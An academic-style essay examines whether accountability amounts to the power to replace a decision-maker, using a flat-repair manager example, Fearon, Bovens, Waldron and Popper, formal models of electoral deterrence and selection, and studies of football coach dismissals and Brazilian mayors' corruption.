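# Accountability as the power to replace the decision-maker

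## What accountability means and what the power to replace is said to supply

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to answer to another for how it uses a power or carries out a task. Political scientists, lawyers, accountants and computer scientists all use the word, but they agree on little beyond that. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a reviewer who found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. One of the simplest conceptions makes accountability depend entirely on whether somebody else can remove an official, a manager or an AI system and put another in its place.

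Suppose a company owns blocks of flats, and its board employs a manager to decide which repairs come first. The manager keeps putting off work on one roof until water gets in and a ceiling collapses, breaking a tenant's arm. The board can dismiss the manager and hire another. If an AI system had been setting the schedule, the board could switch it off and install a different one, probably within the week. Either way, the board stops one run of bad decisions and can hope for better ones, but it still does not know why the repair was delayed, and the tenant has not been compensated. Whether the board has held anyone to account depends on what accountability includes besides the power to replace the decision-maker.

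### Definitions

The board in this case is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf someone else decides. The manager or AI system that makes the decision is the *agent*. A *forum* is whoever has the right to demand an account from the agent. Here the board is both principal and forum, but they can be different. If the tenant goes to court, a judge can question the manager without having hired them or having the power to fire them.

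The simplest definition comes from political science. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first printed in 1999, Fearon (2012) says that an agent A is accountable to a principal B if two conditions hold. A is understood to have a duty to act in some way on B's behalf, and B has the power, under formal or informal rules, to sanction or reward A for what A does in that capacity. A *sanction* is a penalty that an agent suffers because of what it did. By this definition, employees are accountable to their employers, chief executives to their boards and politicians to their voters. Fearon thinks the concept itself is fairly straightforward. He finds it harder to determine what the agent answers for, what penalties and rewards the principal has, and how far these lead the agent to do what the principal would want, which he studies using a model of elections.

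Under the two conditions, a manager can be accountable without having to explain anything. The board only needs the power to fire the manager, or even just to cut the manager's bonus, and it never has to ask a question.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an agent has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the agent may face consequences. The possibility of a sanction matters because without it the agent is only providing information. But he prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish and can still get people redress. In his article, a minister's resignation is one consequence among many, along with fines, disciplinary measures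 and bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament puts pressure on the minister, and the minister puts pressure on the head of the agency.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies this structure to AI. A forum must be able to request information about what the agent did, discuss it, and impose a sanction. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His historical example is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. Under clause 61, the barons elected twenty-five from among themselves. Any four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and the twenty-five could enforce the charter with all their might. The passages Kun quotes give the barons no power to choose another king.

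Kun also adds a step that most definitions leave out, a change to the AI system itself. In his account, punishment and reward are only tools for improving future conduct. This purpose supports replacement more than it may seem to, because if the board only wants better decisions about roofs, a better scheduling system provides them without any hearing. But the board has to know something about what went wrong to recognise a better system.

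*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) treats accountability as, at its core, *answerability*, the duty to report what was done, give reasons for it and face questions. The paper sets three preconditions for this: agent and forum must recognise each other's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the agent, and its scrutiny must limit what the agent can do with the power it has received. This outside scrutiny separates accountability from moral responsibility, which a person can exercise alone by privately judging their own conduct. Enforcement is only one of four goals that accountability may serve, along with compliance, reporting and oversight, and a regime that lacks one of the four still counts as a "surrogate" form of accountability. But the paper also quotes a 2002 passage by Kaler, who describes a "purely coercive" accountability,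 in which people are accountable simply because others can punish them for misconduct. Kaler thinks that this kind, if anything, deserves the name more.

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) argues against Fearon on this point. He starts from the client of an estate agent, who may demand a full account of what the agent has been doing in her name. The account enables her, if she sees fit, to "sanction or replace" the agent. Replacement is therefore part of Waldron's definition, but it comes after the account and draws on it. The agent must explain himself even if nobody is thinking of firing him, and he must supply the facts himself, if at all possible in a form the client can understand. In a footnote that Waldron quotes, Fearon objects that talk of accountability without sanctions "blurs accountability with moral responsibility and does not square with ordinary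 usage."

Fearon's and Waldron's definitions are closer than the exchange suggests. Fearon requires that the principal *has* the power to sanction. The client of Waldron's estate agent has that power but no present wish to use it, so both definitions fit the agent. They differ only when the principal could do nothing to an agent who stayed silent. Waldron would say that such an agent is failing in a duty. Fearon would say that the duty is now a matter for the agent's conscience, which is a fair description of a duty that nobody can enforce.

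Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, makes a distinction that neither of them makes, and it bears on replacement more than any other point in this literature. He too thinks that accountability needs a sanction, but only for failing to explain. A right to punish the agent for bad results is optional. An elected official can often demand full information and reasons from a civil servant without having the right to demote or dismiss one who kept to the rules, and Lindberg counts that as accountability. He is scathing about Bovens, whose definition he regards as the old one in new words. He also requires that the agent have some discretion, because a puppet that merely carries out another's will is not a proper object of accountability. If Lindberg is right, accountability requires that the board can sanction a manager who will not say why work on the roof was delayed, while the power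 to dismiss the manager over the delay itself is extra leverage.

### Four things called responsibility

Someone who asks who was responsible for the ceiling may be asking who caused the outcome, whose role included a duty to prevent it, who is legally liable (and so may owe compensation), or who deserves moral blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew these distinctions, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, sets them out. Each kind of responsibility can exist without the other three.

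The tenant upstairs truthfully told the office that the leak had stopped, so the office moved the roof down its repair list. She is among the causes of the accident, but repairs were never her job, she did nothing wrong and she owes nobody anything. The new manager, whom the board appoints a month later, has every duty towards the roof but had no part in what happened to it. Cranefield and Oren report that the new manager's kind of responsibility is usually called forward-looking, and causal responsibility backward-looking. The company's insurer owes the injured tenant money, though it never touched or managed the roof and did nothing wrong.

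Blame is harder to separate from causation. Suppose a neighbour saw the ceiling sag and kept quiet out of spite, but a warning would have come too late anyway. His silence changed nothing, he had no duty to look after the building, and in many legal systems he would owe nothing. Most people would still blame him, but for his spite rather than for the broken arm. Philosophers generally hold that people deserve blame only for outcomes they contributed to, as *What's my role?* notes, so blame for the accident itself probably does require causation.

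*What's my role?* and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) disagree about compensation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* lists causation as a necessary condition of liability, while *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for another's conduct without having contributed to the harm, as an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence. Both papers agree that identifying who held the role does not settle who is liable or who is to blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* stresses this because people who have identified the duty-holder are easily tempted to end their inquiry there.

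Replacing the manager transfers only one of the four, the role, which passes to the successor on the day of the appointment. The old manager still caused the delay and still deserves whatever blame was due, and the tenant is no closer to being paid for the broken arm. The same holds if the board replaces one AI system with another, though it is also unclear whether the old system could deserve blame at all.

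### Three strengths of the replacement view

The *replacement view* is the claim that an agent is accountable when, and because, a principal can replace it. People easily confuse three versions of it. In the first, the power to replace is necessary for accountability, so no agent is accountable unless a principal can replace it. In the second, that power is sufficient, so any agent that a principal can replace is accountable. In the third and most ambitious version, being accountable is nothing more than being replaceable. The third version implies the first two, but they don't together imply it, since two properties can always occur together without being the same property.

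The claim that accountability requires the power to replace the decision-maker fails as a matter of definition. Any sanction, including a smaller bonus, meets Fearon's second condition. Clause 61 made the king answerable to barons who, according to Kun, could fight him but not appoint his successor. Judges are also hard to reconcile with the claim, since Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, describes them as largely insulated from removal by politicians but subject to the strictest demands to give reasons of any officials.

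A more careful defender would say that milder penalties work only if the threat of dismissal backs them. The manager can ignore a lost bonus and the board's letters only while the job is safe. This argument has some merit, and the US Supreme Court has defended the president's power to dismiss officials on similar grounds. Lindberg cites Nietzsche's idea that people give an account only when someone requests it and has the power to back the request. But this implies only that a forum needs some power. A court can jail a witness for refusing to answer, so it doesn't need to be able to replace the witness.

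The sufficiency claim matters more for AI, because it would make any system that its owner can switch off and replace accountable, contrary to the old IBM maxim that a computer can never be held accountable. The obvious objection is that the board can also replace the lift, and nobody thinks the lift is accountable. The natural fix is to add Fearon's first condition and Lindberg's requirement of discretion, so that replaceability is enough for an agent that makes real choices and has a duty to make them on the principal's behalf. This excludes the lift, but whether it excludes the scheduling system depends on whether software can have a duty, or whether it is enough that everyone understands what the software is for.

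Another objection remains after that repair. Suppose the board dismisses the manager, not over anything to do with roofs, but because the chairman's nephew wants the job. Fearon's principal sanctions or rewards the agent *for* its performance, which a board that fires people on a whim does not do. The defender can appeal here to Ferejohn, who comes about as close to the replacement view as any serious scholar. He separates legal accountability, in which agents must defend their conduct before a third party under standards laid down in advance, from political accountability, in which the principal rewards or punishes the agent directly, for instance by removing it from office. He calls political accountability "fundamentally arbitrary" in the sense that the principal may give reasons or refuse to. Voters owe nobody an explanation for throwing a government out, and electoral practice discourages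 anyone from demanding one. The ancient Athenians used both kinds. They audited officials when they left office, and they held ostracisms, which were votes to banish a man in which no one could give reasons.

Even so, Ferejohn's account of accountability includes more than removal. He treats political accountability as one of two kinds, and a principal can exercise it by cutting an agency's budget or narrowing its remit as well as by removing its head. In the common-sense theory of democracy that he sketches, the people keep the power to remove officials as a "kernel of authority", and those who hold delegated power owe reasons in return. The further they are from the voters, the more reasons they owe, so agencies owe more than legislators and courts owe the most. Agents must not act arbitrarily, even though the principal may choose arbitrarily.

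The best argument that the power to replace is sufficient for accountability is practical. Someone who can dismiss the manager can also threaten dismissal unless the manager explains what happened with the roof. This will usually produce an explanation, along with an apology and perhaps an offer to help with the tenant's claim. The power to replace would then supply the rest of accountability without being the same thing. The argument assumes that the agent wants to keep its post and can give a true explanation, and that the principal bothers to ask for one.

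### Popper on getting rid of rulers

The most famous case for putting removal first comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he blames Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. The question invites answers such as the wisest, the best or the people, but even those who give such answers admit that rulers are not always good or wise. Popper thinks rulers have seldom been above average, morally or intellectually, and have often been below it. He wants to prepare for bad ones, so he asks how to organise institutions to keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage.

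He answers by sorting governments into two types. The ruled can remove the first type without bloodshed, for example at a general election, and traditions stop those in power from easily destroying the means of removal. The ruled can remove the second type only through a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. He calls the first type democracy and the second tyranny, and adds that his argument does not depend on the labels.

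Popper's approach also avoids an old puzzle. If a democrat believes that the majority has a right to rule, and the majority votes for a tyrant, that principle requires him both to accept the vote and to resist the result. Popper's democrat claims only that tyranny is worth avoiding, not that the majority is right, so he can still resist the tyrant without contradicting himself.

This claim about limiting damage is narrower than any claim about accountability. *The Open Society* expressly does not promise that removable governments will adopt good policies, or even better ones than a benevolent tyrant would. It holds that a bad policy people can still work to change peacefully is preferable to submission to a wise tyranny. A government can be removed in this way without having explained anything or repaired any harm. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, makes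 the same observation about ostracism: the Athenians banished a man as a precaution, without trying him or regarding him as guilty. A board that switches off its scheduling system on a hunch is doing something similar. It gets the full benefit Popper describes, because the bad decisions stop whether or not the system understands why it is being switched off, or minds.

The argument covers only the outgoing ruler. Project Syndicate's *democracy without democrats* objects that Popper's definition doesn't help when the people voters remove are the ones who believe in democracy. The board faces a smaller version of this problem whenever the next system turns out worse than the last.

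By the 1980s Popper was asking for more than the power to remove a government. In the Economist article, he wrote that election day ought to be a "Day of Judgment", when the government accounts for what it did and failed to do, and the opposition explains what the government should have done instead. He disliked proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, in which each partner can shift responsibility for a decision onto the others. A governing party that loses its majority may also find a small ally and stay in office under the leader the voters just rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that he overlooked a similar problem in the United States, where different parties often hold the presidency and Congress. In both cases, voters can have the power to dismiss a government without knowing whose record they are judging.

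Popper's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987, first published in *Der Spiegel*) adds, almost without comment, that a government voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep people content, and that it loses this incentive once it knows it is hard to oust. This claim assumes that rulers want to stay in office and will change course for fear of losing it. The power to remove them can limit damage without that assumption, as long as removal works.

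## How the threat of dismissal and the choice of a successor work

The power to dismiss can improve decisions in two ways. The manager of the flats may take better care of the roofs for fear of losing the job, which is *deterrence*. If the board dismisses the manager, the next one may be better at the work, which is *selection*. Selection has no effect until somebody leaves, but deterrence affects people while they are in post, and a board whose threat always worked would never have to dismiss anyone.

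Popper's remark that a removable government has an incentive to keep people content was about deterrence. Economists and political scientists have since built mathematical models of both deterrence and the choice of a successor, mostly with voters as the principal and politicians as the agents. These models leave out a lot, including any explanation the agent might offer, which makes them useful for seeing how much dismissal can do on its own.

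### The threat

Suppose that looking after the roofs properly is a burden of 3 to the manager, in lost evenings and arguments with builders, and that keeping the post is worth 10 in the same units. The board can't watch the manager at work and sees only whether the flats stayed dry. If the manager makes no effort, the chance of a dry year is 0.4, because some winters are mild. Effort raises the chance only to 0.8, because even a well-kept roof can fail in a storm. The board announces that it will keep the manager after a dry year and dismiss them otherwise.

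Effort now raises the manager's chance of staying by 0.4. If the post is worth 10 to the manager, that increase is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than the effort's burden of 3, so the manager makes the effort. If the post is worth only 6, perhaps because a similar firm nearby is hiring, the increase is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and the manager does not make the effort. The benefit equals the burden when the post is worth 7.5. The board cannot use the threat of dismissal to deter an agent that puts no value on staying, as may be true of software.

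Luck matters as much as the value of the post. If effort raised the chance of a dry year only from 0.6 to 0.7, the effort would be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the manager, and the post would have to be worth more than 30 before the manager would make it.

An uncomfortable result of this model is that when the threat of dismissal works, no manager who is dismissed deserves it. A manager who makes the effort still has a bad year one time in five. The board knows this, so after a bad year it has good reason to think the manager did nothing wrong. It has to dismiss them anyway, because a manager who could count on forgiveness would stop making the effort.

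*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) develops a more general version. Earlier theories had voters compare candidates' promises, but Ferejohn pointed out that nothing makes politicians keep them after the election. Voters in his model ignore promises and ask a Kansas farmer's question, "But what have you done for me lately?" In each term, the politician in office learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, and they re-elect the politician if it reaches a threshold.

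The politician does only enough to reach the threshold, which takes little effort in good conditions. When conditions are so bad that the effort needed would outweigh the value of the office, the politician does nothing. Voters therefore have to set the threshold carefully. Suppose a manager would spend up to 10 units of effort to keep the post, the result is effort multiplied by luck, and luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the board demands a result of 5, the manager will reach it whenever luck is 0.5 or better, which is half the time, so the average result is 2.5. If the board demands 9, the manager tries only when luck is 0.9 or better, and the average drops to 0.9. A demand of 1 also gives an average of 0.9, because the manager meets it nine times in ten but never produces more than 1.

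The best threshold in this example is half of what the post is worth to the manager, so the board can ask for more when the post is worth more. Ferejohn proves the same for elections, where voters have more control over politicians who have more to lose. But at least in the simple case he solves exactly, voters gain nothing from raising the value of office past a certain point, and politicians keep the extra value.

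Ferejohn also concluded that voters should apply the same threshold in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his derivation, because he had overlooked that a threshold influences behaviour before it applies. If the board will be easier to satisfy from next year onwards, keeping the job is worth more, so the manager will work harder this year. When luck is evenly spread, as in the example above, the best thresholds fall over time, and the chance of re-election rises from 50 per cent towards about 68 per cent.

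In that solution, the leniency depends on the date, so it helps whoever is in office at the time. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2023), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, instead study incentives that change over each politician's career. They find that first-term politicians should be among the hardest-working and the most at risk of dismissal. After that, good results make a politician safer and bad results make them less safe, and effort tends to decline with tenure. So a board that lets a long-serving manager work a little less hard may be keeping the bargain that got several years of hard work from that manager at the start, rather than neglecting its job.

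### The successor

Selection can work without anyone behaving differently. Suppose managers all try equally hard but differ in ability. Half of all candidates are competent and have a 0.8 chance of a good year, and the rest have a 0.4 chance. The board cannot tell them apart at interview, so a new manager has, on average, a 0.6 chance of a good year.

After a bad first year, the board can work out the chance that its manager is competent. Out of 100 new managers, 50 are competent, and 10 of these have a bad first year. Of the other 50, 30 have a bad first year. Competent managers therefore account for 10 of the 40 bad years, so the chance that this manager is competent has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of a good result next year is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. A new manager from the pool has a 0.6 chance of a good year, so the board should replace the current one. After a good first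 year, the chance that the manager is competent rises to two thirds and the chance of another good year to about 0.67, so the board should keep the manager.

Compared with never dismissing anyone, replacing every manager who fails modestly raises the chance of a good second year, from 60 per cent to 64 per cent. It also removes 10 competent managers for every 100 hired. The right decision depends on who else is available. If the pool had got worse since the board last hired, so that only a fifth of candidates were competent, a newcomer would have a 48 per cent chance of a good year, and the board should keep the manager whose ceiling fell in.

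Fearon's chapter is subtitled *Selecting Good Types versus Sanctioning Poor Performance*, and the contrast matters because he defines accountability in terms of sanctions *for* what the agent did. A board that is only selecting is not trying to punish anyone. It uses the collapsed ceiling to predict how the manager will perform next winter, and would act just as readily on a reliable aptitude test. The manager loses the same salary whether the board is selecting or sanctioning, and may well feel punished in both cases. But a dismissal made purely to select a better manager is closer to recruitment than to calling someone to account. The replacement view misses this distinction because it looks only at the power to dismiss.

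### Why the board may be unable to carry out its threat

The board has to act on the year that has just ended to deter the manager, but it has to forecast the next year to select well. These aims sometimes lead to different decisions.

Ferejohn avoids this problem by assuming that all politicians have the same abilities and preferences. Voters are then indifferent between dismissing and keeping a politician who missed the threshold. As Gieczewski and Li explain, the result of the past term is already fixed, the replacement will be just as good, and later politicians will behave the same whether or not voters dismiss this one. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, observe that discipline in models of this kind relies on voters breaking the tie in one particular way.

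Any difference between the candidates removes the tie. Suppose that excellent references make the board 90 per cent sure that its manager is competent. With the same success rates as before, one bad year lowers its confidence to 75 per cent. The manager then has a 0.7 chance of a good year, compared with 0.6 for a newcomer. After a second consecutive bad year their chances are equal, and the board gains by replacing the manager only after a third. If the board had announced that it would dismiss the manager after a single failure, carrying out the threat would mean giving up a 0.7 chance of a good year for a 0.6 chance. A manager who can see this need not take the announcement seriously.

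The lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* contain an even simpler case. Office is worth 20 to a politician, making an effort reduces the politician's payoff by 10, and each voter gains 5 if the politician makes the effort. If the challenger is identical to the incumbent, voters can insist on effort and get their 5. But if the incumbent has some other advantage worth 2 to each voter, such as experience, voters will re-elect the incumbent with or without the effort. By election day the effort has either happened or not, so they can only choose whether to take the extra 2. The politician foresees this and makes no effort, so each voter gains the 2 but loses the 5.

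Schnakenberg (2019), in *Candidate traits in elections*, reaches a similar conclusion about job qualifications and other traits that voters can observe. These traits help voters pick good politicians. But voters cannot commit to throwing out a well-qualified politician who produces bad outcomes, so better selection can weaken accountability.

A company, unlike an electorate, can sign a contract with its manager that ends automatically after a bad year. The drawback is that the company will sometimes lose a manager it would prefer to keep, and at that point both sides would like to cancel the contract.

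### When hard work hides ability

The conflict is only partial, because selection can itself motivate people. A manager who wants to look competent has a reason to produce good results, even if the board doesn't care about rewarding effort.

In *Accountability and Information in Elections*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) model how the wish to be re-elected motivates a politician to work. Voters see neither her ability nor her effort, and she doesn't know her own ability. They keep her if the results suggest that she is at least as likely as her challenger to be able. She therefore works to make the results look like the product of ability. Voters expect this effort and allow for it when they judge her, so if she worked less, the poorer results would count against her.

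How much the principal learns about a manager's ability depends on how effort and ability combine. Economists call the two *substitutes* when effort can make up for a lack of ability. A manager who cannot spot a failing roof can have every roof inspected monthly and get results much like an expert's. Harder work then gives the principal better results now but a worse idea of whom to keep. In other work, effort and ability are *complements*, meaning that effort widens the gap between more and less able managers. A manager who gets on well with the builders can turn an extra hour of planning into a much better repair, while one whom the builders ignore gets little from the same hour. Harder work then makes the results a better guide to ability, so the principal gains both now and later.

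Ashworth and colleagues give a numerical example in which the loss from worse selection outweighs the gain from more effort. Six politicians in ten are able. With moderate effort, an able politician produces 37 and a less able one 35. With high effort, they produce 39 and 38. Luck adds random variation to these results, with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the value of office from 5 to 10 moves politicians from moderate to high effort, which adds 2.4 to the average result in the first term. But the gap between the able and the less able shrinks from 2 to 1, so voters make more mistakes about whom to keep. The chance of having an able politician in the second term falls from about 76 per cent to about 69 per cent. The second term is the last one in the model, so nobody makes an effort in it. An able politician then still produces 36, while a less able one produces nothing. The voters' total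 over the two terms falls from just over 63.69 to just under 63.51.

That is a loss of about 0.3 per cent, and it requires an extreme assumption about the last term. The example proves that a stronger incentive can leave the principal worse off, but it gives no reason to think this is common. The problem also shrinks when almost all candidates are good or almost all are bad, because there is little to gain from choosing between them.

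Their finding about expectations may be more useful in practice. The result a politician needs to keep her job depends on how hard voters think she is working, which in turn affects how much she gains from working harder. The same rules and pay can therefore support more than one stable level of effort. Two companies with identical contracts could settle into quite different habits, and the one with the leaking roofs couldn't fix the problem by copying the other's contract.

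All these models assume that the principal judges probabilities correctly. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017) instead model voters who make a mistake that psychologists have long documented, attributing people's conduct to their character when luck or circumstances mattered more. They find that this mistake can improve politicians' behaviour, because voters take good conduct as a sign of lasting merit and reward it with re-election. It also leads voters to choose worse leaders and undervalue a free press. By the same reasoning, a board that ignores outside conditions such as the weather might motivate its managers to work harder but still keep the wrong ones.

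### Doing what looks right

An agent's wish to stay in post can help the principal by making the agent work harder. But it may also lead the agent to do what the principal *believes* is right while knowing that it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering.

In the model, an official chooses between two actions, and a second decision of the same kind comes up later. The public's view about which action is better is more likely right than wrong. The official knows which action is better. She probably shares the public's aims, but she may want the opposite. She likes both making the choice she prefers and being in office.

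Suppose that there are two decisions to make, that the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time, and that 70 per cent of officials share the public's aims. If the public made both decisions itself, it would get 1.2 of them right on average. An official whom nobody can remove would follow her own judgement both times and get 1.4 right on average.

In the next case, the public votes on whether to keep the official after her first decision, before anyone can see how it turned out. If she cares more about staying in office than about making the choice she prefers, she takes the popular action whatever she knows, and the voters keep her. Her first decision is therefore right 60 per cent of the time, as often as public opinion is. She faces no election after the second decision, so she follows her own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On average she makes 1.3 right decisions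 out of two, fewer than if she could not be removed. If public opinion were right 70 per cent of the time and her judgement 60 per cent, the public would do best to make both decisions itself, and the removable official would again rank second of the three arrangements. The election does not improve selection either, because good and bad officials take the same first action and voters learn nothing about them from it.

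In Ferejohn's model, a more valuable office gives voters more control, but in this one it can cause the trouble. The effect differs because the principal can observe different things in each model. Ferejohn's voters can't see effort, but they feel the results before they vote.

Removal works better when officials care more about the decision than about the job. They then follow their own judgement even when voters can remove them, so an official who takes the popular action is more likely to share the public's aims. Voters keep her and replace one who takes the unpopular action, and with the same percentages the average rises to 1.44. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because officials are most likely to put these ahead of their own careers. A public that knows enough about the question may do better still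 by deciding directly.

Quick feedback can also stop pandering. Suppose that an official values staying in office twice as much as making the choice she prefers, and that there is some chance that voters will learn before the election whether she was right. Universal pandering can then persist only if that chance is at most one in four. If it is more than one in two, even officials with the opposite aims make the right first decision, because they fear exposure, and the average rises to 1.7. Deterrence is most effective in this case, but it does not improve selection, because all officials make the right first decision and the public enters the second with the same 70 per cent chance of a well-meaning official as before.

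The board may need five winters to see the value of a thorough roof repair, while a freshly painted lobby impresses it at the next annual review. Maskin and Tirole compare their results with research on corporate finance, in which managers threatened with takeover or replacement choose inefficient investments because they pay off quickly.

Officials whom nobody can remove are the better choice when the public knows little about the question, when finding the answer is costly, or when the results are slow to appear. The cost of finding the answer matters because officials who can be removed may pander. An official who may lose her job for acting on what she knows has less reason to find it out, and she would rather spend the money on opinion polls. Technical decisions may therefore belong with judges or appointed officials. Maskin and Tirole would give these officials narrower powers than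 elected ones, because the public can't use what it learns from their decisions to remove the bad ones.

They also consider conflicts between a majority and a minority. Suppose that the tenants elect the manager. Most of them want the lobby painted, but the few on the top floor want the leaking roof repaired. A manager who needs votes will paint the lobby, even if the leak harms the top floor far more than the paint pleases everyone else. When such harm is likely enough, a manager whom the tenants cannot remove serves them better as a whole. When it is only moderately likely, an elected manager can do best, provided that the manager cares more about the decision than about re-election.

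Maskin and Tirole call officials who face re-election "accountable" and those who don't "nonaccountable". This definition adopts the replacement view, and they show that accountability in this sense can make decisions worse.

### What dismissal needs

The threat of dismissal deters misconduct only if the post remains worth keeping. Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973), the forerunner of Ferejohn's model, gave politicians a last term that was known in advance. Ferejohn explains that a politician in a last term has nothing to lose, so voters have no reason to grant that term. If they refuse, the term before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Barro suggested that a party could promise its politicians a later appointment in return for good behaviour. Another remedy is a pension that the politician forfeits for misconduct.

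The threat of dismissal also works only if losing the job would leave the agent worse off, and it is weaker if the agent can expect to return. In a pure two-party system, the losing party returns as soon as the winner fails. Ferejohn found that voters have less control in such a system than in one where defeat is final. A company that alternates between the same two repair contractors has the same problem. Choosing a better successor doesn't require the agent to fear dismissal, because a board can replace an incompetent manager even if the manager wants to leave.

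Deterrence requires results that depend on the agent's effort, and selection requires results that depend on the agent's ability. In both cases, the principal must see the results before deciding whether to keep the agent. Maskin and Tirole think independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office can help, because they examine how elected officials have performed and make voters more likely to find out in time. They suggest, more tentatively, that evaluators should not face re-election, since they might otherwise pander to the same voters.

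Replacing an agent also requires a successor. For deterrence, almost any willing candidate is enough. Ferejohn's challengers make no credible promises and have no special talents, and they matter only because they are available. But the threat fails if the candidates collude, for instance by agreeing to take turns in office and do very little. For selection, the successor must be better on average than the agent who leaves, by enough to cover the cost of the change. A board gains nothing by hiring a replacement with the same fault. In the example with competent and incompetent managers, drawing a new manager raises the chance of a good year by 0.1. A board that looks only one year ahead should therefore keep its manager if the handover costs more than a tenth of what a good year is worth.

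Finally, the principal has to be willing to act, which is hardest when the principal is a large group. Ferejohn shows that such a group can lose control entirely. Suppose the tenants vote on whether to keep the manager, and each votes according to the money spent on their own flat. The manager needs only a bare majority and will look after whichever tenants ask for least. Those who get nothing lower their demands to join the majority, and others undercut them, until no one demands anything and the manager does nothing. The tenants can recover the control a single owner would have if they all agree to judge the manager by the state of the whole building. But they may find it hard to agree on a standard, and the manager has a strong incentive to win a few of them over by offering them new kitchens.

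## What dismissal has achieved among people

The effects of dismissal are harder to measure than to model, because organisations don't dismiss people at random. They usually do it after bad results, and better results often follow bad ones whoever is in charge.

### Football managers and regression to the mean

Football clubs often dismiss managers, sometimes in mid-season, and everyone can see the results every week. Those results can mislead. Suppose that there are 160 teams, that each wins half its matches in the long run, that no match is drawn, and that managers make no difference. Over any four matches, one team in sixteen, or ten teams, will lose all four through bad luck. Over the next four, these ten will win two each on average, whether or not they change managers. If all ten clubs dismiss their managers after the fourth defeat, the new managers will appear to have raised the number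 of wins from none to two.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and luck doesn't carry over, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. The board that owns the flats can make the same mistake. After the wettest winter in years, the next one will probably be drier, and a manager who starts in between may get credit for an improvement the weather caused.

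The remedy is to compare clubs that dismissed their manager with clubs that had an equally bad run and kept theirs. If five of the ten clubs had kept their managers, their teams would also have gone from no wins to two. Jan van Ours and Martin van Tuijl made this comparison in *In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams* (2016). They studied fourteen seasons of the top Dutch league and used bookmakers' odds to measure how far each team had fallen short of expectations. Teams did better after a dismissal, but they recovered about as well after similarly disappointing runs when the manager stayed.

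So the clubs were not generally choosing better managers, or at least not ones who made a difference in the same season. The main weakness of the comparison is that some clubs may have kept managers they had good reason to trust. If so, the managers who left might have recovered less well than those who were kept, and dismissing them achieved more than it seems. The comparison also can't measure deterrence. Every manager in the league knows he may lose his job after a long losing run, and all of them may work harder because of it.

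### Mayors in their last term

To measure deterrence, researchers need a comparison group that does the same job but has no chance of keeping it. Term limits provide one, since mayors in their last permitted term must leave office whatever the voters think.

Under a 1997 constitutional amendment, Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms but not three. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending ten to fifteen auditors to each for about a week to check how the municipality had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the audit reports to compare first-term mayors, who could stand again, with second-term mayors, who could not. Its main sample has 476 municipalities, all with fewer than 450,000 people.

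Under second-term mayors, about 7.4 per cent of the audited money went on corrupt transactions. Some towns paid firms that existed only on paper. In one town, officials posted calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm belonging to the mayor's brother replied in time. Under first-term mayors, the corrupt share was 1.9 percentage points lower, or about 27 per cent. The gap widens to 2.7 points after adjustment for differences between the mayors, the towns and the states.

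This looks like deterrence, because the mayors who had already survived an election stole more. They should have stolen less if elections mainly worked by weeding out dishonest mayors. Ferraz and Finan also compared second-term mayors with only those first-term mayors who went on to win again, since politicians clever enough to win re-election might also be better at stealing. The second-term mayors still stole more, by 4 points, or 3.4 after allowing for the effect of the audits on the election.

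Second-term mayors may also steal more because they have had time to learn how. The gap remained when they were compared with first-term mayors who had earlier experience in office, but Ferraz and Finan accept that they cannot rule out learning completely. Their best evidence against it comes from offences that voters were unlikely to notice, such as holding a tender with too few bidders or spending a health grant on teachers' salaries. First-term mayors committed these about as often as second-term mayors did. If practice explained the gap, second-term mayors should have committed more of these offences too, whereas fear of the voters should affect only what voters can see. The same result shows that the deterrence was limited, because wanting to keep their jobs did not lead mayors to commit fewer of the offences that voters were unlikely to notice.

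The main weakness is that first and second terms were not assigned at random, so towns that re-elect their mayors may differ from towns that don't. Ferraz and Finan checked this by comparing towns where the incumbent had narrowly won or lost the previous election, since chance largely decided those races. They found gaps of 2.8 to 4.7 points, depending on the method. These are similar to the main result, but they come from only 328 towns, and the smallest could easily be due to chance.

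The gap was 9 points in towns without local media, but it almost disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. The most likely explanation is that journalists and prosecutors restrain mayors in their last term too, so the hope of re-election makes less difference, even though local media also give voters the information they need to punish a corrupt mayor. If so, the power to remove somebody matters most where no other forum can call them to account.

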